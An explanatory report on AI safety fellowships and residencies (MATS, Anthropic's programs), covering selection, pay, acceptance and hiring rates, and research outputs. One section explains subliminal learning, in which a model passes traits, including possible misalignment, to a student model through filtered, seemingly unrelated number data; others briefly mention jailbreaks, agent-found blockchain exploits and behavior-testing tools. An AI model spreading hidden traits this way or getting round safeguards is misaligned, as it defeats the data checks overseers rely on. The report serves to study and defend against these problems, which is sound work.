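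MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants to mentor in oversight and control (61 percent), but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability (29 percent). Half of the 12 advisors worked on interpretability in some form, so a lack of expertise among them does not easily explain the gap. They may have thought the field already had enough interpretability mentors, or the applicants may have been weaker. Either way, newcomers who wanted to study interpretability had fewer possible mentors than the number of researchers who applied would suggest, although the seven accepted mentors took 18 participants between them.

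MATS at first kept the advisors' names secret so they could be honest about colleagues. A commenter objected that statistics about the advisors' fields did not let outsiders check the chain of trust. MATS later named ten of the twelve, including Nanda, Perez and Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn had been a MATS participant only two years before, which shows how much influence recognition can bring. Nanda and Perez had influence over which other researchers could mentor, as well as over their own fellows. MATS excluded advisors' ratings of themselves.

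### The Residency

In August 2026 MATS announced a longer program, the MATS Residency, for people with substantial research experience. It lasts 6 to 24 months and will take up to 30 people a year. Its Anchor track offers researchers a staff post of up to two years as an alternative to a doctorate or postdoc, and its Incubation track is for people starting a new research agenda or organisation.

The Bridge track is for experienced people from other fields who need a record in AI safety that employers will recognise. It might suit a machine-learning professor or a cybersecurity specialist. Such people often lack contacts, time to learn the field and a "legible record" of safety work, according to MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*. Residents who are new to safety begin with an orientation week and a short project that applies their existing skills to a safety problem.

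Bridge also admits MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". MATS does not explain why they might be unable to join. Some may have visa problems, and others may have been turned down and want more work to show before they reapply. MATS evidently expects that some people who finish its fellowship and want a lab job will need a further period of paid research before they get one.

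Residents work in blocks of about 12 weeks. At the end of each block, according to MATS's *How it works*, they submit their results and a plan for the next one, and a panel of staff and outside advisors decides what support they should get. Advisors also assess Bridge residents' portfolios. A "Placement Desk" looks for jobs, introduces residents to employers and provides referral letters. Newcomers in the fellowship rely mainly on one mentor's word, whereas MATS itself vouches for residents. A letter from MATS may carry less weight with employers than one from Nanda or Perez, so the portfolio will probably matter more.

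The application suits some people whom other programs find hard to judge. MATS asks for a sample of work but lets referees confirm an applicant's contribution if their best work is confidential. A former OpenAI resident who left without a paper could apply this way. Applicants also have to say what they would do without a place, which may help MATS pick people for whom the Residency would make a difference.

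Bridge is not open to people new to research, so a self-taught programmer with no research to show would still have to start with the fellowship or a smaller project. MATS planned to make its first offers in late December 2026, and the first residents will start in early 2027.

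## Anthropic's residencies and Fellows Program

Anthropic's researchers mentored newcomers through MATS before the company had its own safety fellowship. In December 2024 it announced the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people outside the company to do safety research with its staff and publish the results. By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and over a third of the fellows from past cohorts had gone on to work at Anthropic. The company had earlier offered a residency for people changing fields, and it now offers another for senior people.

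### The early residency

Anthropic's *Resident*, an undated posting from before the Fellows Program, offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of research alongside mentors at the company. Applicants needed to know Python, linear algebra, calculus and enough deep learning to implement its basic methods, and to have significant experience in research or software engineering. Anthropic said it was open to "non-traditional backgrounds", but the strong candidates it described had mostly published research in another field or worked as software engineers. It hoped residents would consider a full-time job there if the residency went well.

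Anthropic wanted residents who cared about making AI safe, a criterion that OpenAI's 2026 Residency posting did not list. But the stated aim of Anthropic's residency was to "grow as a machine learning researcher", and the topics ranged from interpretability to scaling laws. Anthropic also said that its staff worked as one team on a few large projects. A resident might therefore have appeared in the middle of a long author list, as Kamal Ndousse did on the 25-author transformer paper, and another employer would have struggled to tell what the resident had contributed. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many residents it took or how many stayed.

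### Research from outside the company

Anthropic planned a six-month pilot of its Fellows Program for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. Fellows would not be Anthropic employees. They would work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, visit Anthropic's offices, and use only open models and public interfaces. Each fellow would meet weekly with Anthropic staff to discuss research and was meant to finish with a safety paper as first or joint first author, which they could show other employers even if Anthropic did not hire them.

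Fellows received $2,100 a week, or about $55,000 over the six months, roughly half what an OpenAI resident earned in the same time. Anthropic also set aside about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing and other research costs.

The program grew out of projects that Anthropic's staff were already doing with outside collaborators. They had completed about a dozen in the year before the announcement, many of which were published in leading journals or at leading conferences. One of the resulting papers reported that debates between more persuasive language models lead to more truthful answers. Anthropic concluded that it could speed up its safety research by supporting talented people in their first projects, whatever their previous experience. Several of its employees had started as outside collaborators. The first list of possible mentors included Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger, Jan Leike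 and Nina Panickssery, who had been a MATS participant the year before.

Anthropic mainly had mid-career technical professionals in mind. It was as interested in people new to AI safety as in people who knew the field, provided they could already program and had exceptional technical ability. Applicants could show this ability through a degree from a top program, competition prizes or substantial open-source work.

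### Eight hours of tests

Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic and runs the Berkeley office where fellows work. A newcomer who also applies to Astra or OpenAI's Safety Fellowship may well deal with Constellation again.

*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that applicants send a CV, work samples, referees' names and an explanation of their interest. The process then includes a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

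When recruiting for October 2025, Anthropic stated how long each stage of the application would take. Applicants first took a 90-minute Python test, in which they reorganised ordinary code and adapted it to new requirements. Anthropic collected written comments from their referees at the same time. The next stage was a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. Applicants who reached the final stage discussed research ideas with a team leader for 15 minutes, then completed a five-hour project at home and discussed it for half an hour. The whole process took about eight hours, which is less than Neel Nanda's applicants spend before anyone looks at their work. Only applicants who had passed the coding stages were asked to do the five-hour project.

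Fifteen minutes is very little time to judge someone's ideas, and the employers MATS interviewed tended to think that doing so takes weeks. Anthropic's tests were much more reliable for identifying fast, careful programmers, so they suited the people MATS calls iterators. The 2026 postings list similar stages but not their lengths, so the balance between assessing ideas and testing programming may have changed since.

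Anthropic tells applicants, "You don't need a PhD, prior ML experience, or published papers." It says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields, but doesn't say how many lacked a doctorate. Cleverhack puts the acceptance rate near 1.6 percent, so applicants with no PhD, ML experience or papers are probably competing with many people who have all three.

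Fellows must also have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them. This rule may matter more than the one about doctorates to a self-taught engineer in Lagos or Jakarta. MATS sponsors visas for participants who need them.

### Four months on a pitched project

Anthropic has changed the length of the program twice. In August 2025 it offered two months, with four more if the collaboration was going well. By January 2026 it offered four months with a possible extension. It had also raised the stipend to $3,850 a week, the same amount OpenAI later chose for its Safety Fellowship, and the research budget to about $15,000 a month. Rumage puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for the four months, so a fellow now earns more in four months than the first cohort did in six.

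Fellows usually start from a mentor's idea. According to *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a paper that came out of the program, full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute write proposals of about 700 words. Each project has to be feasible for one or two people in four months. After a competitive selection, mentors pitch the successful proposals to the new fellows, who choose a project and shape it with the mentor. The first round of selection for the January cohort, in December 2025, included 74 proposals.

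A fellow therefore begins with a question that experienced people have already compared with dozens of others. This keeps a newcomer from spending the first two months on a project that could not have worked. But it also makes a good paper better evidence that the fellow can carry out research than that they can choose what to research, as with the fellows Nanda supervises.

### Papers, offers and hires

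Unlike Google and OpenAI, Anthropic has published conversion rates several times, but each set of figures counted something slightly different.

| When | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined |
| January 2026 | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer |
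| June 2026 | No new figure | 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows published work | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined |

The earliest figures appeared in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), which relayed a post by Anthropic, and in *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, a copy of Anthropic's announcement for the following year's cohorts. The January figures are from Anthropic's job posting. A later version of the posting, for cohorts starting in July, gave the same share of offers. Rumage reported the range in June.

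Fellows can decline Anthropic's offers, and some presumably do because they prefer another lab, a nonprofit or a doctorate. The share of fellows in any group who joined should therefore be no higher than the share who had offers. The change from "over 40%" to a range of 25 to 50 percent suggests that some cohorts had much lower rates than others, though Anthropic did not break the figures down by cohort.

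Producing a paper is also different from publishing work, because a fellow can produce a paper that no conference has accepted, and published work can include a blog post or a software tool. Several fellows may co-write one paper, so 130 fellows with published work could have far fewer than 130 publications between them.

The groups also differ greatly in size. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, 40 percent of it was four to six people, and one person more or fewer would have changed the figure by seven to ten percentage points. Thirty-five percent of 200 is 70 people. The exact number of hires could be somewhat lower, since Anthropic counted only past cohorts, but it had clearly hired many more fellows than in the first year, even though the percentage was lower.

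Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. If 50 of the 200 had only just finished or were still working, and had published nothing, the 130 with published work would be 87 percent of the other 150, slightly better than the first cohort. Anthropic has not said how many fellows were in that position. Its falling percentages could mean that the program became less selective as it grew, or just that many participants were recent.

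Even the lower figure is high for a program that recruits from outside the company. It is weak evidence of how much the fellows learned, because Anthropic had tested them for hours before they began and had asked for people interested in a job there.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (2025) came from one of the early projects. Anthropic credits it to the fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le, with others, and lists the mentors as Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who runs a separate research group. The team found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

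The researchers used a model that preferred owls as the teacher. The teacher generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained a second model, the student, on them. The student acquired the preference for owls, although the sequences contained only numbers. Misalignment could spread in the same way. Rigorous filtering of the numbers did not stop the effect, but it disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

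That last result is a clue to the explanation. The paper includes a proof for a single, very small training step, and a simplified version of the argument is short. A neural network's behavior depends on a long list of internal numbers, its parameters. Suppose that the teacher and student both start with parameters θ, and that giving the teacher its preference changes them slightly, to θ + d. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately

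Jd

where J is a table showing how much each part of the output changes when each parameter changes. If the student now trains to copy the teacher's output, its parameters move by a small positive multiple of

JᵀJd

The inner product of that movement with d shows whether the student moves towards the teacher. It is a multiple of |Jd|², which is a square and so cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, doesn't move in the teacher's direction at all. The input doesn't need to mention owls, but the two models must share a starting point, because otherwise the same change in output can correspond to quite different changes in parameters.

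The finding matters because labs often train new models on text generated by older ones. A lab might check this text for harmful content, find none, and still pass on a fault from the older model. Text from a model with a different base model should not have this effect, but a lab that trains on its own models' output may well be using models that share a base.

Anthropic's posting doesn't describe what Cloud and Le had done before the program, so we can't tell from the paper alone how much the fellowship advanced them. The paper shows that people without access to a lab's internal models could make a discovery directly relevant to how labs train their models.

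### Can a model recognise a good safety project?

Baig and colleagues began the TASTE project to find out whether AI models could take over part of a mentor's job. Mentors have to compare proposals before anyone has run an experiment, and there is no answer key for these judgements. The researchers therefore tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced safety researchers do.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 93 proposals that researchers had presented to fellows in late 2025 and early 2026, and had it work out what questions might have led to them. They added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. They then used the same model to write three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

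Ten safety researchers, recruited from MATS and Constellation, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also recorded their confidence.

The researchers working alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that researchers made after a discussion and with strong confidence. For the final test they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time.

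The team classified 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Another 17 percent arose because someone had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion could correct in a minute or two.

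The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 percent of pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing would often score between 40 and 60 percent, so this result was barely distinguishable from chance. The other models scored no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent with more computation before answering. It scored 69 percent on pairs written for different questions, which implies a very poor score on the 18 pairs written for the same question. On those pairs, the models seem to have given too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, though they were instructed not to.

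Readers of the forum version of *TASTE* questioned its comparison of models with people. One objection was that the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models had not. A team member replied that a capable model ought to make better use of extra thinking time than of a simulated discussion, but accepted that comparing the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion would be more precise. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

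A third objection was that Anthropic could use the test to train models with better research taste in general, and so speed up AI development as well as safety work. The reply was that labs already have easier ways to improve judgement on problems with measurable answers, and that nobody knows how well gains on one hard-to-check test carry over to others. This is a fair answer for a test with 92 pairs, but less reassuring if others use the same method to build much larger tests.

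In December 2025 the team also entered two model-written proposals in the real selection meeting for the January fellows, without telling the selectors. The team had chosen the best two of 40 proposals the model wrote and lightly edited them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues took this partly as evidence that models can produce good ideas and partly as a sign of how little a hurried reviewer can tell about a proposal.

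The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so someone with only half a year in the field could help set the standard of expert judgement for this test. That recognition is striking, and perhaps unavoidable in so young a field. But the 53 percent agreement is a reason for newcomers not to take one mentor's rejection of an idea too seriously.

### Whose paper is it?

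Hasan Baig, the fellow on the TASTE paper, is its first author and lists the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation. The other two authors, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton, work at Anthropic, and Benton is on its list of mentors. Cloud and Le are also listed before their mentors on the subliminal learning paper, as is usual in machine learning. Danielle Ensign led the study of whether language models leave conversations, with Kyle Fish, another Anthropic mentor, as a co-author.

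The fellow gets to be lead author of a paper co-written with a well-known researcher, and the mentor gets several months of the fellow's work on a question that the mentor may have proposed. Readers can't tell from the order of names who thought of the question, so the mentor's reference still matters.

*rTaste* (2026) and *TasteVal* (2026), two papers on testing the research judgement of AI systems, cited TASTE within about two months of its release. A citation may only acknowledge related work. Tools are better evidence because people have to find them useful. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on open-source circuits with the Anthropic researchers Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Their software draws a graph of some of the steps a language model takes to reach a particular answer. Researchers can then change the strength of one internal feature and see whether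 the answer changes as expected from the graph. Anyone can run the software on the models it supports.

Petri, another project by fellows, is a free tool for testing how models behave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes it as a framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Researchers can use it to look for bad behavior across many situations without writing each one by hand.

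Anthropic has adopted some of the fellows' work. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls this method a key part of the stricter protections it introduced for its more capable models. Because Anthropic supervised the research, its use of the method is a less independent endorsement than a rival lab's would be, but it counts for more than praise in an announcement because the company was willing to rely on the method in its own products.

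### More tracks under one name

By 2026 Anthropic had expanded the program beyond safety by adding a separate security track. Two fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, had already worked on a project in which AI agents found exploits worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists five tracks for the January 2027 intake: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy (at the Anthropic Institute).

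Security is close to safety, reinforcement learning can be used either for safety research or to make models more capable, and work on making machine learning systems run faster mostly contributes to capabilities. Someone who sees "Anthropic Fellow" on a CV now has to ask which track the person was in, much as an employer had to ask what a former Google Brain resident had worked on. Anthropic's announcement for the safety program doesn't make clear whether its total of more than 200 fellows includes people from the other tracks.

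Anthropic also offers two fellowships that are quite different from the Fellows Program. The *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position is for people in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law who have a doctorate, are completing one, or have equivalent research experience. The other fellowship, for scientists and engineers, requires a doctorate and several years of experience, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. Both pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months from January 2027.

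These fellows mainly help Anthropic test and improve how Claude reasons in their own subjects. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that more than 20 scientists took part in a pilot earlier in 2026, and that Anthropic uses their tests and datasets in Claude's training. The fellows are already recognised experts when they join. Someone who wanted to learn alignment would be better off in the safety track, which pays less than two-thirds as much.

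### The new Residency

In late 2026 Anthropic opened applications for the Anthropic Residency, which adapts the Fellows Program for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Residents get a mentor, time for private study, talks and a computing budget. They work with Anthropic's most advanced models, preferably in its San Francisco offices.

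They need no background in machine learning, so in one sense they are newcomers. Anthropic argues that as models improve, the most important part of AI research is increasingly framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often already have this skill. The employers who told MATS that conceptual thinkers would become more valuable expected much the same change.

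The TASTE results lend some support to this view, because models were still poor at judging safety proposals in a year when they could write much of the code. But safety researchers also agreed very little with one another until they had talked. A physics professor with excellent judgement about physics might still not know which alignment projects matter after six weeks. Anthropic addresses this by pairing each resident with a mentor. One possible mentor is Sara Price, who was a MATS participant in spring 2024, so a full professor could learn the field from someone who was a trainee less than three years earlier.

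### Places for people starting out

The Fellows Program still admits people new to AI safety, and it has many more places than the pilot's 10 to 15. Anthropic first designed it for mid-career professionals, but USC Viterbi recommends it to students about to graduate. Anthropic has kept its promise not to require a doctorate or papers, at least in its stated rules.

An applicant with no credentials still has to pass the coding tests, find referees and stand out among experienced applicants. Anthropic says strong candidates may have research experience, experience working with language models and open-source contributions. Someone with none of these could gain some before applying by doing a small public project or joining a part-time program such as SPAR.

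Anthropic has not published the share of fellows who had neither a doctorate nor earlier safety research, or the share of that group who finished a paper or found a job. These figures would show how well it serves such people. The totals it does publish would look the same if most of its successful fellows had been physicists with doctorates or people who had already spent a year in MATS.

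## Who was chosen, and whether being chosen showed ability

None of the main programs for newcomers required a doctorate, but in recent rounds those with known acceptance rates rejected more than 90% of applicants. The people who got in may have been the most able applicants, or they may have had better contacts and the right citizenship. MATS, which has released the most data on this, compared fellows' test scores from when they applied with the ratings their mentors later gave them.

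| Program | Years | Length | Pay per month | Position | Formal requirements | Expected output | Acceptance rate | Hired by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain / AI Residency | 2016 to at least 2019 | 12 months | | Inside Google | Degree or equivalent experience; programming | Research projects | | |
| OpenAI Scholars | 2018–2021 | 3–6 months | $7,500–10,000 | Outsider | Underrepresented group; US work permit; programming | Blog posts and an open-source project | 1–1.5% | |
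| OpenAI Fellows | From 2018; replaced in 2022 | 6 months | | Inside OpenAI | Past projects or serious self-study | Research project | | All 6 in the second class |
| MATS | From 2021 | 10–12 weeks, often extended | $5,000–6,400 | Outsider | Two referees | Research plan and talk; usually a paper later | 5.7% (summer 2026) | |
| OpenAI Residency | From 2022 | 6 months | $17,500 | Employee | Technical tests; no other studies | Work on a team's project | | |
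| Anthropic Fellows Program | From 2025 | 4 months (at first 6) | About $16,700 | Outsider | Referees; programming; US, UK or Canadian work permit | Public research, usually a paper | 1.6% (autumn 2025) | Over 35% |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 2026–27 | 5 months | About $16,700 | Outsider | Referees | Paper, benchmark or dataset | | |

Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published acceptance rates for their residencies. Only Anthropic has given a conversion rate that covers several cohorts. MATS has no such rate because no lab runs it.

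The programs differ more in pay than in formal requirements. In autumn 2026, MATS paid $5,000 a month, less than a third of what the labs' safety fellowships pay, plus housing, meals and travel. Its new Residency, for more experienced people, offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to cleverhack.

### How few got in

Cleverhack took the 1.6 percent acceptance rate for Anthropic's fellows from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a forum post from May 2026. The post calculated the rate from 32 participants and more than 2,000 applications for the autumn 2025 cohort, and called it an upper limit. Those numbers probably come from *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025), a Virginia Tech news item about one successful applicant, which reports 32 places for 2,000 applicants. Anthropic does not appear to have published either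 number, and the rate covers only one cohort.

The figures for MATS are better documented. In summer 2023 it accepted 69 of 461 applicants, or 15 percent. For summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 percent. Applications grew almost fivefold in those three years, while the number of places less than doubled.

The 2026 numbers come from an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026, in which MATS (2026) reviewed how it selected fellows in order to plan the next round. Its section *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number remaining after each step. A language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. Scores from AI-graded rubrics then helped reduce that number to 804. Streams invited 519 of these to a test or interview, or otherwise considered them closely, and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126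 and placed the other 63 on a waiting list.

So nine applicants in ten met the minimum standard, and most of them were rejected in favor of others who had also met it. The standard may have been low. But earlier, when the acceptance rate was still about 15 percent, Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety.

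The chance of an offer also depended on the subject. MATS made offers to 6.4 percent of the people who applied for experimental research, 5.2 percent for theory, 3.8 percent for policy and strategy, and 2.2 percent for computing infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people count more than once. In 2023, acceptance rates varied much more between individual mentors, from zero to 31 percent. One mentor took nobody because no application was good enough. Whether a given person got in could easily have depended on which mentor they applied to.

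A very low acceptance rate is weak evidence that the successful applicants were exceptional, because it depends partly on how many people apply, and one newcomer can be rejected by half a dozen programs in a year. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, accepts about 3 percent of applicants and says similar programs accept between 1 and 5 percent, but nobody knows how much their applicants overlap.

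Rejection is even weaker evidence of ability. MATS wrote in 2023 that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", because mentors' time was its scarcest resource. Some rejections are also mistakes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes being rejected from every project at SPAR, the part-time mentoring program. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised by the result and got in touch. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, and yeedrag was given a place. Without that follow-up, an applicant would have taken the rejection as a judgment of their ability.

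The same applicant spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, thirteen on forms for particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Someone with a demanding job could not do this for many programs at once.

### Without a doctorate, but seldom without a degree

A program can be open to people without doctorates and still admit almost only people who have been to university. The best figures on participants' education are for the 60 people in MATS's summer 2023 program. Thirteen percent had a doctorate and another 10 percent were working toward one, so more than three-quarters were not on the doctoral route.

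Eighty-eight percent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and most of the other 12 percent were still studying for one. Thirty percent were students, including the 20 percent on master's and doctoral courses, so about 10 percent must have been undergraduates. That leaves about 2 percent, or roughly one person in 60, with neither a degree nor a place at a university. The published percentages are rounded, so the true number could have been zero or two.

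All the alumni who answered the survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* had a degree. The highest was a bachelor's for 40 percent, a master's for 40 percent and a doctorate for 20 percent. According to MATS, 48 percent of the participants in the winter 2023–24 program were studying for a degree.

The labs have not published comparable figures. Google's residents had degrees ranging from bachelor's to doctorates, though Ishaan Gulrajani, who had left college without a degree, was an exception among those Google profiled. OpenAI (2018) described its first Scholars as "experienced software developers". It said the eight people in the next class had backgrounds in subjects including literature, philosophy, cell biology and quantum physics. These programs widened the range of people who studied deep learning, but mostly by bringing in educated people from other fields.

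The programs opened alignment research to people without doctorates, including some who had never formally studied machine learning. There is very little evidence that they opened it to people without any university education.

For most applicants, earlier research is the practical substitute for a doctorate. The *Roadmap* post estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person accepted by a full-time, paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. The estimate may be too high, and the writer had no data from the programs. It is consistent with Anthropic's promise that applicants need no published papers, since people with papers can apply too.

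*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports that mentors mostly asked about two of the applicant's earlier projects: a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and tests of how well models act autonomously. They showed much less interest in the applicant's software engineering or survey paper on AI deception. Experience close to a mentor's own subject seemed to count most.

A newcomer can get such experience by doing easier programs first. The *Roadmap* post recommends starting with short courses, then a technical bootcamp, then part-time unpaid fellowships such as SPAR, which accepts about one in five applicants, and finally full-time paid fellowships. It warns that someone may need several part-time fellowships to produce one strong result, and that the whole process usually takes a year or more. MATS also advises applicants to join programs like SPAR, do their own projects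 and publish their findings.

This route is cheaper than a doctorate, and people can follow much of it while keeping a job. But it takes up evenings and weekends, and those who know about it early have an advantage. Kidd does not think AI safety research requires a doctorate, but has said that the field's slow growth resulted in "a highly elite set of programs and job market".

Knowing how people in the field argue also helps. MATS scored applicants on their theory of change, the field's term for an explanation of how one's work would reduce the risk from AI. In randomly chosen pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 65 percent of the time, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, compared with 50 percent for a score with no predictive value. A safety program can reasonably ask for this explanation, though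 a good answer may partly reflect familiarity with the field's online forums.

### Referees and work permits

Applicants need someone else to provide a reference, though they can learn to program or write a theory of change alone. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* uses data on the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 to give an idea of how much the choice of referee matters.

Only 250 applicants named a referee from an AI safety organisation. Streams ranked 19.6 percent of them, compared with 7.2 percent of everyone else. The share was 11.3 percent for applicants with a referee from academic machine learning, and 4.4 percent (13 of 296) for those with a referee from an industry other than AI. A self-taught engineer whose only possible referee is a manager would usually be in this last group.

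The reference itself may not have caused the difference, since someone who can name a safety researcher as a referee has often worked with one and so has relevant research to show. Among finalists for experimental research, those whom streams ranked were more likely to have such a referee, but having one was a weak predictor of being ranked. It scored 57 percent on a measure where a useless predictor scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Much of the advantage evidently either took effect before mentors looked at the applications or reflected other strengths.

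MATS also compared fellows' referees with their later performance, though only for the winter 2026 cohort. In *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with a referee from a safety organisation got an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 from their mentors, and the other 54 got 7.31. The difference is small, and once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions of the mentors' ratings.

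Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning scored lower than the others, 7.18 against 7.67. With so few people, this could well be chance. Still, it is weak evidence against the idea that a conventional academic reference identifies good safety researchers, and it fits what employers told John Teichman about professors who call all their students brilliant.

The table in the reference analysis also shows a higher selection rate for applicants with a government referee (12.2 percent) than for those without one (8.3 percent), although the written conclusions describe it as lower.

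Work permit requirements exclude people for reasons unrelated to research. Virginia Tech called the 2,000 applicants to Anthropic's program "global", but Anthropic, unlike MATS, does not sponsor visas for its fellows.

### What MATS's scores predicted

In 2023 MATS believed that some of its participants would never do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process would have identified them. For the next round it paid an outside organisation to test applicants' programming. By 2026 it had data from three rounds that used the same coding test, and could check whether the scores had been useful.

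Accepted MATS applicants tended to have higher coding scores than rejected ones. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a random accepted applicant had a better score than a random rejected one 71 percent of the time for the winter 2024–25 cohort, 70 percent for summer 2025 and 78 percent for winter 2026. Only the winter 2026 figure uses actual offers, because MATS inferred admission from other records for the two earlier cohorts.

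But the scores did not predict mentors' ratings of the fellows. A correlation of 1 would mean that better coders always got better ratings, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, among 57, 70 and 71 fellows respectively. MATS's analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The data cannot establish that coding skill has no bearing on alignment research, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Someone admitted with a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent paper, that a brilliant coder could get in without, so the weaker coders among the fellows would tend to be better in other ways. This pushes the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings toward zero or below it, even if coding skill helps everyone who has it.

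The detailed ratings contain a hint of this. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get somewhat lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. One would expect this if MATS had sometimes accepted excellent programmers who cared less about safety. The result is good evidence against using small differences in coding scores to choose between finalists, but it doesn't show how the applicants with the worst scores would have done, because hardly any of them took part.

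MATS then tried to predict the ratings from everything it had recorded about each application. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS reported that these features explained 8 percent of the variance in ratings for winter 2024–25, 34 percent for summer 2025 and 26 percent for winter 2026. The accompanying text puts the share below 25 percent, but the figures for summer 2025 and winter 2026 are higher than that.

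Even these figures are probably too high, because a calculation with many predictors and few people also finds patterns in noise. With p meaningless predictors and n people, it will on average appear to explain this share of the variance:

p / (n − 1)

For the earliest cohort, MATS used three to five predictors for 57 people: the coding score, level of education and counts of skills at different levels. Noise alone would explain 5 to 9 percent of the variance, so the 8 percent may be noise. For the later cohorts, MATS added four scores from reviewers. After the usual correction for noise, the predictors explain about a quarter of the variance for summer 2025 and 12 to 15 percent for winter 2026. The reviewers' scores may well have helped, since the applications were almost useless for prediction without them.

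There is also a bias in the other direction, because the fellows had all passed the same selection and resembled one another more than the applicants did. The features might have predicted more if MATS had admitted people at random. The ratings are also a rough measure of ability. They average a mentor's opinion of a fellow's skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment, and MATS had warned in 2023 that mentors have different standards. Some of the variation in ratings that the applications failed to predict must have been due to differences between mentors.

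Publications depend less on one person's opinion. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that the features separated fellows who later published from those who did not with 72 to 78 percent accuracy, again on a scale where guessing scores 50. But MATS tested the predictions on the same people it had used to make them. The smallest group had only 21 members, and its plausible range ran from 56 to 97 percent. Recent fellows had also had little time to publish. Only 12 of 87 from winter 2026 had done so, compared with 31 of 33 from one 2024 extension group.

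These samples are too small to settle much, and the analysis is careless in places. For example, the number of finalists for experimental research is 638 in one part and 791 in another. But the general result is believable. A place at MATS probably shows that someone is better prepared than the average applicant, because the process removes people with little demonstrated research or technical skill. Selection is a poor guide, though, to which of two finalists will do better. Anthropic's TASTE project found much the same problem with proposals, which experienced researchers working alone could barely agree on.

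### What alumni thought had helped

In the third quarter of 2025 MATS asked its alumni how the program had contributed to their careers, and 123 people replied. The most common answers were:

- greater research or technical skill: 32
- a stronger résumé: 30
- professional connections: 24
- a reference from the mentor: 21

Another 13 mentioned individual support from MATS staff. According to MATS's written summary, alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, but in its table skill ranks first by only two.

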